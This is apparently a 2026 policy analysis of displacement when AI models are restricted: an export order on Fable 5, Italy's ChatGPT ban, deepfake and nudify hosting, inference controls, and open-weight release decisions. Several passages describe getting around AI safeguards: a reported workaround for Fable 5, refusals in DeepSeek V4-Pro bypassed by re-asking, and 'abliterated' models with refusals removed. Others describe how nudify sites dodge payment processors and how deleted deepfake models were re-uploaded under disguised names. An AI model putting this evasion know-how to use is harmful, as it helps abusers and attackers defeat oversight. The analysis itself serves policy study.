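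The personal blog post *Quantitative Analysis* gives weekly shares of traffic calculated from OpenRouter's data feed. Traffic is measured in tokens, the fragments of words that models process.

| Week in June | Anthropic | Z.ai's GLM | DeepSeek | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 19.1% | 0% | 28.9% | 3.4% | 10.5% |
| 9–15 | 20.7% | 0% | 24.5% | 2.9% | 8.7% |
| 16–22 | 17.7% | 4.7% | 25.3% | 4.3% | 7.7% |
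| 23–29 | 17.6% | 6.7% | 22.1% | 4.5% | 7.3% |

The post concludes that GLM took the share Anthropic lost, and it lists GLM's share as zero in each of the first two weeks, 2–8 and 9–15 June. But its own daily figures show an older model, GLM-5.1, handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, or between 1% and 2% of the total. The GLM column therefore seems to count only the new model, GLM-5.2.

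Timing is a bigger problem for the conclusion. Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 on 16 June and released it for download the next day, in the same week that Anthropic's customers were looking for alternatives. On the three days between the order and the announcement, GLM traffic was 42, 36 and 50 billion tokens, below its earlier average. Two of those days were a weekend, but the figures show no sign of a rush to Z.ai before it announced the new model.

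GLM-5.2 would probably have attracted users anyway. It scored 62.1 on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, against 58.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Tom's Hardware, and the blog post puts its price at a tenth of Fable 5's. Customers were already moving to cheaper models. In the week to 15 June, the three most-used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese, and Digital Today links their lead to American companies' pricing changes. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) likewise describes American firms adopting Chinese models largely to cut costs.

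The order may still have helped GLM-5.2. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the model ranked first among accessible models partly because Fable 5 was switched off. Four weeks of data from one marketplace are not enough to separate the two effects.

The size of the fall also depends on the starting week, since Anthropic's share fell 3.1 points from the week it launched Fable 5 but 1.5 points from the week before. Anthropic still handled roughly a fifth more tokens at the end of June than at the start because total traffic grew. Even if the order caused the whole 3.1-point fall, it reduced Anthropic's OpenRouter share by about 15%, though the share might have kept rising if Fable 5 had stayed on sale.

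OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) states that its figures don't cover the whole market or use through a developer's own service, and that tokens don't measure users or spending. Some models also need more tokens for the same job. Willison quotes tests in which GLM-5.2 produced 43,000 tokens per task and GLM-5.1 produced 26,000, so token counts could rise when customers upgrade, even if the market hasn't grown.

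### Was the capability available elsewhere?

Anthropic made the displacement argument after the government acted on a report of a way round Fable 5's safeguards, saying that other models already offered what the workaround had obtained. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same software weaknesses. The original report contained one demonstration of an attack, and all eight models Anthropic tested on it, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the attack.

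If the results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 because of that report prevented almost nothing, since anyone could get the same output elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this answer and chose the tests, but it named the models, so a competitor or government laboratory could check the results.

The argument applies only to the contents of one report, not to everything the models can do. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting weaknesses than any other model and all but the most skilled people. If that is right, the capability is not widely available, and the case against controlling Mythos 5 needs a different reason, such as how few organisations had access to it.

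Official tests a month later found a gap between the best American models and Kimi K3, a leading Chinese one. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the assessment by the British and American government testing bodies, published on 23 July. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of 41 software weaknesses, while the strongest closed models averaged about 20. It completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the best closed models.

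The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. Outside the test, an attacker therefore chooses between a stronger model that usually refuses and a weaker one that usually doesn't. Withdrawing a model with safeguards hinders attackers less than withdrawing the same model without them. Since Anthropic sold Fable 5 with heavy safeguards and gave Mythos 5 only to vetted defenders, the order probably prevented little harm, while the defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks.

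### What the order changed afterwards

Counting users does not capture all of the order's effects. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, faster warnings about misuse and staff for joint research. It also added a filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but refuses more harmless requests.

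OpenAI also limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request. The restriction on one company led to pressure on its main American rival, so restrictions now cover more of the industry. This looks like the example-setting that defenders of unilateral action hope for, although the government did most of the persuading.

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the order made the risk of depending on American models real rather than theoretical, because businesses and public bodies in allied countries lost access without warning. They recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access, run models on their own infrastructure and keep open-weight models as a hedge. If governments follow this advice, the next American order will reach a smaller part of the market. This displacement is still a forecast, and it would take years to appear in usage figures.

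### Italy's ChatGPT ban

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced an order against OpenAI, accusing it of collecting personal data without a legal basis and failing to check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy, then restored it on 28 April after adding privacy notices, an age check and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training.

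In their first paper on Italy's ChatGPT ban, from 2023, Kreitmeir and Raschky compared the output of about 8,000 professional developers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. Searches for ways around internet blocks and use of the Tor network rose at the same time. This suggests that many people restored their access within days.

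Their later version, which covered more than 36,000 developers, makes the large early fall look less certain. Less experienced Italian developers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became slower at routine tasks. According to Hua, experienced developers' overall output didn't change.

Italian users could get around their ban with a VPN, but they had few chatbots of similar quality to switch to. Fable 5's users had many substitutes but no way around the suspension. Programmers in both cases were soon working at about their usual rate, the Italians by evading the ban and Fable 5's users by switching to other tools. Another restriction of either kind would have had a limited effect on use by itself.

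The Italian regulator objected to how OpenAI handled data and wasn't trying to reduce use of ChatGPT. OpenAI changed some of its data practices for users across Europe. The ban lasted only four weeks and many people got round it, but it had a lasting result because OpenAI wanted to keep the market.

The same regulator had less success with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that rejected its authority. In January 2025 it asked DeepSeek how it used personal data, and the company replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The regulator then ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. The regulator's leverage depended on how much the company wanted Italian customers.

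### The Brussels effect

Rules can also spread without a treaty, because a company that must obey strict EU rules to sell in Europe may find it cheaper to follow them everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the Brussels effect. She argues that it requires a large market, a capable regulator, strict rules, customers who can't easily move out of the regulator's reach, and a product that is hard to split into regional versions.

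Under the last condition, AI rules fall into two groups. A developer trains and tests one underlying model for the whole world, so a dangerous-capability test carried out for Europe also benefits Americans. Likewise, it would make little sense to secure the model's parameters against theft in only one country. But a company can quickly switch off a feature for European accounts, as Apple and Meta did. Rules about testing, security and incident reports should therefore have more effect abroad than rules about what a product may show its users.

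OpenAI wrote one governance framework to meet both the Californian and the European rules. By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the EU's Code of Practice. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that refuse the code must still comply with the law and show in some other way that they do.

These signatures don't prove that the EU changed anyone's practice. Most of the signatories already had safety frameworks, and the code's safety chapter drew heavily on them, so the code may mostly reflect what companies were already doing. The laws most plausibly help by stopping companies from quietly abandoning their existing practices. Even that effect is limited, since neither Europe nor California prevented Anthropic in February 2026 from replacing its commitment to pause.

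The companies most likely to serve displaced users are also the least likely to be affected by the rules. No Chinese developer had signed the code by August 2025. Europeans can download a model made in Beijing even if its developer has no office, bank account or customer in the EU.

The June order spread in the same accidental way. The government restricted foreigners' access, but Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so the rule applied worldwide overnight. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to start tracking which employees and contractors are foreign nationals. If developers build such checks, the next order could apply only to the people it names, and Americans would keep their access.

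### Risks at home and risks from abroad

Whether a developer's withdrawal from a country counts as success depends on where the harm would have happened. A chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm or mishandles a customer's medical records harms its users. A country can deal with much of this harm alone, because it regulates the service its own residents see. If the developer withdraws, residents lose the product's benefits but are no longer harmed by it, though they may switch to something worse.

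A modest rule that companies apply worldwide can prevent more cross-border harm than a complete local ban, because a cyberattack or an engineered disease can start outside the country it hits. Suppose 100 AI-assisted attacks hit European organisations each year, and people in Europe launch ten of them. If a developer withholds its model from Europe and nobody there finds a substitute, Europe avoids at most ten attacks. If a European rule instead leads the developer to install a safeguard worldwide that stops 30% of these attacks, Europe avoids 30.

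The same reasoning applies to accidents inside a laboratory. An AI system that escapes from its developer's test environment in California can reach computers anywhere, including in countries where it isn't sold. Only a government with authority over the developer can directly require better containment. Other governments have to rely on control over access to their markets, diplomacy or the developer's own caution.

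The effort of switching models deters some users more than others. A teenager looking for company may not bother to seek out a foreign chatbot, but a state-backed hacking group will look for another model.

### Britain's limited leverage

Britain has experts and one of the leading laboratories, but its market is much smaller than Europe's. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) argue in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that Britain has limited international leverage because it lacks America's direct influence over the industry, the EU's power to shape markets and China's economic weight. A developer that disliked a costly British rule could stop serving British customers and lose much less revenue than if it left the European market.

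Ritchie and colleagues nonetheless propose a flexible British regulator to oversee the most advanced AI development. The objection that Britain's market is too small to influence companies is weaker than it sounds, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Britain has direct authority over research done in the country, but research is also the work a company could most easily expand elsewhere if the rules became expensive.

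The British government has chosen to seek international agreement first. In a speech on 30 November 2026, published by the Prime Minister's Office as *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham indicated these principles should come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee requested in September.

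A compact that included the United States and China would cover far more frontier AI development than a British law could. Both countries signed the declaration from Britain's first AI summit in 2023, so getting them to negotiate is possible, but the declaration was not binding. Waiting for a compact would also delay domestic laws that are useful on their own. A British incident-reporting law would work even if no other country copied it, because its benefit is information about what British companies and services are doing.

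### The bills before Congress

Unlike Britain, the United States hosts most of the companies at the frontier, so a federal law could reach development as well as sales. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals as of 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None is law, and none would override stronger state laws.

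| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions against third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Displacement weakens some of these powers more than others. Evaluators inside an American laboratory can catch a badly contained experiment whatever Chinese companies do, because the danger comes from the laboratory itself. Blocking a release helps only while no comparable model is available elsewhere, as the dispute over Fable 5 showed. Limits on capability growth are the most vulnerable, because their benefit shrinks as foreign developers catch up, while the burden on American companies lasts as long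 as the limits do.

Blocking a release can still give defenders time to repair their systems, and the Kimi K3 results suggest that this time could be useful. It is uncertain how much time they would gain, and the SAFE AI Act may come too late to affect current models. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so they would first apply to systems that nobody has built yet.

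## Restrictions on hosting AI models and services

A government that can't make a foreign developer obey its rules may still have authority over the companies that host the developer's model for users. These hosts are fewer than the users and easier to find. But if one host refuses to offer a model, its customers may just switch to another host.

### What each kind of host can stop

A person who requests an image from an AI website may be relying on several companies. 404 Media, a technology news site, reported that Civitai, where people share AI image models, passed its users' requests to a company called OctoML, which generated the images on Amazon's servers. Any of the three companies could have ended the service, at least until the others found a replacement.

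| Host | What a refusal stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Repository that stores model files, such as Hugging Face or Civitai | New downloads from that site, and the search page that helps people find the file | Copies people already have, and uploads to other sites |
| Cloud or inference company that runs models for customers | Use by people without suitable hardware, if no other company will run the model | Other companies with the same file, and users with their own machines |
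| App store | Easy discovery and installation on a phone | The same service's website or chat bot |
| Payment firm | Ordinary card payments | Cryptocurrency, gift credits and middlemen |

Payment firms have the most influence over businesses that want to stay respectable. In May 2025, Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company cited new laws and pressure from payment processors.

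"Nudify" services, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude, are better at getting paid without card processors. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) looked closely at 28 of these sites. Some showed a normal card checkout but settled the payment in cryptocurrency. At least four took Telegram Stars, a currency that people buy through Apple's and Google's app stores. One site advertised for people to collect its payments through their personal Venmo or Revolut accounts, promising them $1,000 to $5,000 a month.

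The same sites depend heavily on a few technical suppliers. Of the 181 nudify sites ISD found, 58% used Cloudflare to deliver their pages and another 16% used Vercel, so these two companies could disrupt about three-quarters of them. ISD warns that operators could quickly rebuild elsewhere. But more than half the visits to the ten largest sites came from people who went straight to the address, so operators who moved might still lose customers, as reopened attack-for-hire sites did.

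### Why the size of a model matters

To answer at a useful speed, a computer has to hold a model's parameters in fast memory, usually on graphics processors. The memory needed is roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the bits used to store each one, divided by eight to convert bits to bytes. A model with one trillion parameters stored at 4 bits each therefore needs

**1,000,000,000,000 × 4 ÷ 8 = 500 billion bytes, or 500 gigabytes**

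Powerful home graphics cards have about 24 gigabytes of memory each, so the model would fill 21 of them, not counting the extra memory it uses while running. Almost everyone who uses such a model does so through a company that runs it for them, even if the file is free to download.

An image generator with three billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, needs only 6 gigabytes of memory. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) reports that SDXL, a popular image model, requires 8 gigabytes and the video model Wan 2.1 requires 24. The paper also describes a guide to cutting the time Wan takes to make a clip on consumer hardware from 50 minutes to five.

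As a rule of thumb, the companies that run a very large model matter more than the repository that stores it, while the repository for a small model matters mainly before people have made copies. But 500 gigabytes is a barrier only to individuals, since a company, a university or a well-funded criminal group can rent servers, including in other countries. Developers also keep fitting more ability into smaller models, so a capability that needs a data centre this year may run on a home computer later.

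### The closure of MrDeepfakes

Sexual deepfakes provide the best evidence on hosting restrictions because hosts have acted several times and the models involved are small. MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known sites for fake pornography of real people, closed on 5 May 2025. According to a notice quoted in NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025), the site closed because it lost a critical service provider, which also caused it to lose its data, and it would not relaunch. MrDeepfakes was itself a result of displacement, as it opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfakes forum in 2018.

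Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, followed three other forums from November 2024 to September 2025. They compared each forum's section for AI fakes with a synthetic control built from its other pornographic sections. They did not name two of the forums, to avoid sending them visitors.

| Section | Posts per week after the closure, compared with the synthetic control |
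|---|---|
| 4chan, "Adult Requests" | +3,294 |
| Website A, AI and fakes | +737 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | +103 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | +17 (not significant) |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | −65 (not significant) |

Deepfake posting did not collapse when MrDeepfakes, its most notorious site, closed, but people moving from there probably can't account for most of the growth. An earlier count found about 48,700 posts on the site, or roughly 130 a week over its seven years, while Websites A and B alone gained about 840 a week. MrDeepfakes was probably busier than its average by 2025, and a post there may have contained more than a post elsewhere, but the gap is large.

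Better AI tools could explain much of the rest, because they would increase posting in the AI sections but not in the ordinary pornographic ones, as displacement would. Other events happened around the same time. A week before the closure, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent and requires platforms to remove them on request. Website A's growth began in March, around the time Britain started enforcing its online safety law, and 4chan had been offline for much of April.

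Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro counted posts and contributors, not viewers, so total viewing could have fallen even as posting rose. They also found no sign that the three forums were taking material down. The study therefore tests closing one site while similar sites continue undisturbed, and provides little evidence about what would happen if several closed together.

### Civitai's files came back

Civitai's ban removed tools for making images. Most were LoRAs, small add-on files that let a general image model reproduce one person's face and body. Someone can make a LoRA from as few as 20 photographs.

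Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Civitai's advance notice helped users start an archive before the deletions. They re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the files to Hugging Face under names such as "Test model", and built a website where people could look up a deleted model and find its disguised copy.

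Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found that a few accounts had uploaded much of the material. Hugging Face removed some of the files after the reporters sent it a list, but left others up and did not ban the main uploaders. A host that acts only on individual reports will struggle to keep up with people who can upload in batches.

The files were still circulating the following year. Cui and colleagues collected links posted on 4chan between January and March 2026, including links to 1,451 sexual models. Nearly all came through a single archive site. The original hosts had deleted 63% of the models on that archive at least once, but people could still download them.

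The copies on Hugging Face are strong evidence that deletion doesn't destroy a file, but weak evidence that use recovered. They amounted to about a tenth of what Civitai had deleted. Civitai had also offered names, preview pictures and a tool that generated images on the site, while the archive required users to know where to look and to run the model themselves. Many casual users may have given up even if every popular file survived. On the other hand, a few hundred files could have accounted for most of the use. Counts of downloads or images from before and after the ban would show whether use recovered, but neither 404 Media nor Cui and colleagues had them.

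People who want to make these images also depend less on model repositories than they used to, because a video model can now animate a single photograph without a LoRA of the victim. Cui and colleagues identified 24,105 fake sexual images and videos on one 4chan board in 41 days, and 56% depicted non-celebrities. The video model Wan had produced about two-thirds of the videos. Civitai's ban mostly reached models of famous women, so it covered a shrinking share of the abuse as the technology improved.

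Skilled users also pass on what they know. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) linked people who share files and answer beginners' questions to 56.3% of the cases in which a forum member started making images. If beginners need that much help, losing a convenient host probably stops some of them. Medeiros and colleagues regard Civitai's policy as proof that hosts can take effective action.

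### Use of "nudify" services

Visitor counts come closer to measuring use. In 2023 the research company Graphika found that 34 providers of fake nudes received more than 24 million visitors in one month. ISD's 181 sites averaged 40.1 million a month between December 2025 and March 2026. Between the two counts, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 sites. Eleven sites had shut by February 2026, at least in California (Mantzarlis, 2026, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*).

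The lawsuits evidently did not end the trade. The two totals can't show how fast it grew, though, because ISD counted five times as many sites. The average per site fell from about 700,000 visitors to 220,000. In both totals, people were probably counted once for each site they visited, and neither total is based on the same sites over time.

Lakatos and Mantzarlis reviewed 85 nudify sites in 2025. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or delivery for 62 of them, and 53 let customers sign in with a Google account. The researchers called the trade "remarkably resilient", but most of its suppliers had not refused to serve it. Resilience to lawsuits against a few operators doesn't show that the sites could survive a coordinated refusal by their suppliers.

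Apple and Google acted against nudify apps in their app stores. ISD easily found the apps there in March 2026, but the same searches no longer returned them in June. Patane's *(Don't) Look at This Photograph* describes other ways to find these tools, including tutorials for installing modified apps from outside the official stores and Facebook advertisements that lead to a nudify service through harmless-looking addresses.

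The clearest change in a hosted service involved Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. In late 2025, users began replying to women's photographs with requests for Grok to undress them. xAI, which runs Grok, limited image editing to paying users on 9 January 2026 and added further safeguards on 14 January. ISD counted more than 428,000 posts asking to change a woman's clothing or appearance between November and the end of March. Only about 33,000 of these were posted in February and 15,000 in March. Grok also appeared to have stopped producing the images.

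Some of the fall would have happened anyway as the publicity faded, and the number of people who moved to a nudify site is unknown. The restriction still mattered because Grok had been producing so many images. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate of 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or about 270,000 a day. The 4chan board, where open models dominate, produced about 590 a day. "Sexualised" covers milder images than the ones on 4chan, but even a tenth of Grok's output would have far exceeded the board's. A popular service that needs only a one-sentence prompt may do more damage than a small model that anyone can run at home.

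Australia has used the law against nudify services. In late 2025 a British company withdrew three of them from the country after a warning from the regulator, eSafety. They had received about 100,000 Australian visits a month. According to eSafety's *Another three 'nudifying' services go dark in Australia*, the three later returned under new owners with age checks. By June 2026 the seven most-used services had either withdrawn or taken steps to comply. The age checks should keep out some of the schoolchildren who use the tools on classmates, but adults can pass them and make the same images. eSafety gave no figures on where the former visitors went.

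After the same Australian regulator raised concerns, Hugging Face changed its terms for account holders worldwide, who must now take steps to reduce the risk that models they upload will produce child abuse material. Australia is a small market, but its regulator's concerns led to a global change because Hugging Face uses one set of terms for everyone. The change will matter only if Hugging Face enforces it better than it enforced its earlier rules.

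### What a regulator can require of hosts

Governments can also let hosts keep a model and regulate how they run it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists 20 ways to govern inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers. Ansari notes that the main legal thresholds, such as the EU's, are based on the computing used in training and don't count inference.

| Requirement | What the host does | Whom it misses |
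|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Ties each request to an identified account | People with false or borrowed identities |
| Licensing and access control | Gives a model only to approved customers | Approved customers who hide their purpose |
| Output filtering | Blocks dangerous answers | People who disguise requests |
| Geofencing | Limits where a model runs or who can reach it | People who appear to be somewhere else |
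| Usage limits | Caps how much each customer can do | People who spread work over many accounts |

All five miss anyone who runs a copy on their own hardware or uses a host abroad that ignores the rules.

Ansari rates 15 of the 20 measures, including these five, as ready to use because large providers already sell the technology. Current customer checks mostly confirm who holds an account and are less rigorous than banks' identity checks. The ratings are largely one person's judgement, though a second rater agreed on five of the seven measures in a random sample.

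A safeguard that is ready for use may still not provide enough protection. Ansari considered 12 kinds of opponent, one for each combination of three skill levels and four roles, such as an ordinary user or a company that runs the model. Output filtering was adequate against two of them, partly effective against five and inadequate against five. No measure was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Fine-tuning, or further training, can also remove safeguards built into a model, although a host can still apply separate filters and close accounts.

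A ban on hosting can prevent more attacks than a duty to check customers, but checks preserve lawful use and leave records that could help police find attackers. Suppose 100 people use domestic hosts to run a large open model for cyberattacks, and 60% of those turned away find another way to run it. A ban leaves 60 attackers. Checks that catch half of the original 100 leave 80, because 50 go unnoticed and 30 of the other 50 move elsewhere. The checks would reduce harm more than the ban only if the records led to enough arrests or deterred enough people.

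### The proposal on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Smalley (2026) writes in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the report's examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the programming tool Cursor. These companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The committees' chairs recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

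The danger here is mainly to the organisation that uses the model. The committees warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways ordinary tests miss, and that China's government wants other countries to depend on them. A contractor that switches to a sound American model avoids both problems, so displacement would be the purpose of the rule. The proposal would do little about criminals, who don't need federal contracts, and would leave the model files available to everyone else.

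The rule's coverage might be lower than it looks. The committees found that much of the use is hard to track. Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi, a Chinese model, according to a CNBC report quoted on Slashdot. A contractor whose programmers used that tool could break the rule without knowing it. One group of recommendations, headed "Know What Is Running", addresses this problem.

The chairs compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American phone networks bought because it was cheap and later had to remove at a cost of billions of dollars. The comparison exaggerates the difficulty of switching for a company that only rents access to a model, since it can often change models easily. It fits better where a company has fine-tuned a Chinese model and built products around it.

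The committees also concede that the United States lacks an open-weight model that can compete on price and performance. Until it has one, contractors barred from using Chinese models would have to pay more or accept a worse tool. Blocking pirate sites seems to have helped legal services more once Netflix was well established, and a ban on Chinese models would likewise burden contractors less if a good substitute came first.

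### The burden on lawful users

Critics object that hosting limits fall mainly on people and companies, such as Airbnb, that have done nothing wrong. Abusers have the strongest reason to keep copies or find another host, while lawful users tend to accept the loss. Civitai's deletions included two models of Vladimir Putin, which someone might have wanted for satire. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that Civitai, under pressure from its payment processors, also banned several kinds of sexual content that need not involve any real person. Careless site blocking in piracy enforcement harms lawful users in the same way, but no court limits a payment firm's decision.

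Restricting nudify services would affect hardly any lawful users. In February 2026 a group of internet safety organisations called for a complete ban, arguing that "this functionality serves no good purpose". Someone could in theory alter only pictures of themselves, but the services advertise that they can undress any woman, and the loss to that rare customer is small compared with the harm to victims.

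That reply doesn't work for general-purpose models, so defenders of regulation rely instead on limiting the checks to risky uses. In an earlier statement on DoorDash, the House Select Committee on China favoured both stronger American alternatives and safeguards tailored to sensitive applications.

Targeting identity checks can greatly reduce the time they take from customers. Suppose a host has a million customers, 100 of whom intend serious harm, and a five-minute identity check stops 50 of those. Checking everyone takes about 83,000 hours of customers' time, or nearly 1,700 hours for each person stopped. If the host checks only the 1% who ask for the most capable models or unusually heavy use, and that group includes the same 50 people, the time falls to about 17 hours for each person stopped.

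Stopping a serious cyberattack is well worth seventeen hours. The case for checks is strongest at companies that run the largest models, because few users can do without those models. It is much weaker for downloads of a small image model, since anyone can avoid the check by getting the same file from an archive.

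## Controls on releasing open-weight models

A control on an open-weight model has to work before the developer publishes it, because nobody can delete the copies that people have saved on their own disks. Closing a website can destroy the files it hosts, as it did with Megaupload, but it doesn't remove those copies. After publication, authorities can only make the copies harder to find or run. The Chinese model Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, so most of its users depend on a host to run it.

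Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for the government. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists the controls a developer permanently loses by publishing a model's weights. The developer can no longer monitor use, improve safeguards when someone finds a weakness, choose who has access or withdraw the model. Lawful users value this permanence because they can build on a model that nobody else can change or discontinue.

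Refusals trained into the model survive publication, but users can often get past or remove them. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, and the testers got past this by asking again. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism, reports a pilot benchmark in which "abliterated" models, copies altered to stop them refusing, had almost no guardrails. Open models can also be cheaper to use. A long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with either of two Claude models, an estimated $46 with the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro got less far. An attacker who moves from a closed model to an open one may therefore do more damage (k above 1).

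A developer can leave time for checks by offering hosted access before publishing a model's parameters. Moonshot opened its Kimi K3 model to users on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the parameters by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July. It reported that K3 scored 32% on a test of writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open model in June. Moonshot still published the parameters. Testers can evidently learn a good deal in a week, but the delay works as a control only if somebody is willing and able to stop the release.

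### The least cautious developer decides

If several developers could each publish a model of similar ability, such a model becomes available as soon as one of them does. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg studied this kind of situation in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They imagine a group whose members all want the common good, and any member can take an action that affects everyone. Each judges separately whether the action would do more good than harm, and it happens if even one thinks it would. The person who overestimates its value the most therefore decides for the group, even though nobody is reckless or selfish.

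Suppose publishing a certain model would do more harm than good, and each capable developer has an independent 10% chance of mistakenly concluding otherwise. The chance that the model is published is 10% with one developer, 41% with five, and 65% with ten. If one of the ten resolves never to publish, the chance falls only to 61%.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend giving weight to what the rest of the group would decide, for instance by following a majority vote. A developer that is alone in wanting to publish should suspect it has made a mistake. In AI, being alone is weaker evidence of a mistake, because companies also keep their parameters private to protect their income. A rule that let any one party veto a release would have the opposite fault, since the most pessimistic party would decide and some useful models would never come out.

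### Marginal risk as a test

The displacement argument applies to release decisions through marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of existing technology. If attackers already have an equally good unrestricted model, withholding another one prevents no harm. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) urged researchers to assess the marginal risk of open models, but found that the research available at the time was insufficient to do so.

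OpenAI applied the test in August 2025, before publishing its gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it, as an attacker might. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on security contests that involve breaking into systems. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model below the company's "High" threshold of dangerous capability. Compared with other open models, it might have added slightly to biological capability but did not substantially advance it. The finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

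That conclusion concerned the models of 2025. On an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, gpt-oss-120b scores about 141, and Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores about 152. A developer that repeated OpenAI's comparison today could release a much more capable model and still find little marginal risk.

Moonshot used a different comparison in October 2026 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an improved version of K3. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company does not want open-weight models to surpass the best existing models, open or closed, at hacking. It says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and argues that open access also helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review.

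Moonshot's comparison is an easier test to pass than OpenAI's was. The closed models in it usually refuse attackers' requests, so they are poor substitutes for an open-weight model. The fairer comparison for misuse is with the best model attackers can already use without restriction, which is normally another open-weight model.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot noticed that the model became better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training continued. It traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both from the version it meant to publish and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

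It then gave the same test to the published version and to one trained without the removals. Each version had to attack recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, with protective features switched on. It received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and succeeded if it could run code of its choice on the target. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives scores for two other open models.

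| Model | Share of hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as published | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removals | 90.5% |

The removals doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. Most of the hacking ability therefore seems to come from general training in coding and problem-solving, so it may be hard to publish a strong programming model that can't hack.

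The benefit also depends on DeepSeek's model, which scores 85.7% on this test and is the best open model available to an attacker. If Moonshot had published the version without the removals, the attacker could have got 90.5%. The restraint therefore lowered the best available score by at most 4.8 points, about half of the 9.5 points it took off Moonshot's own model.

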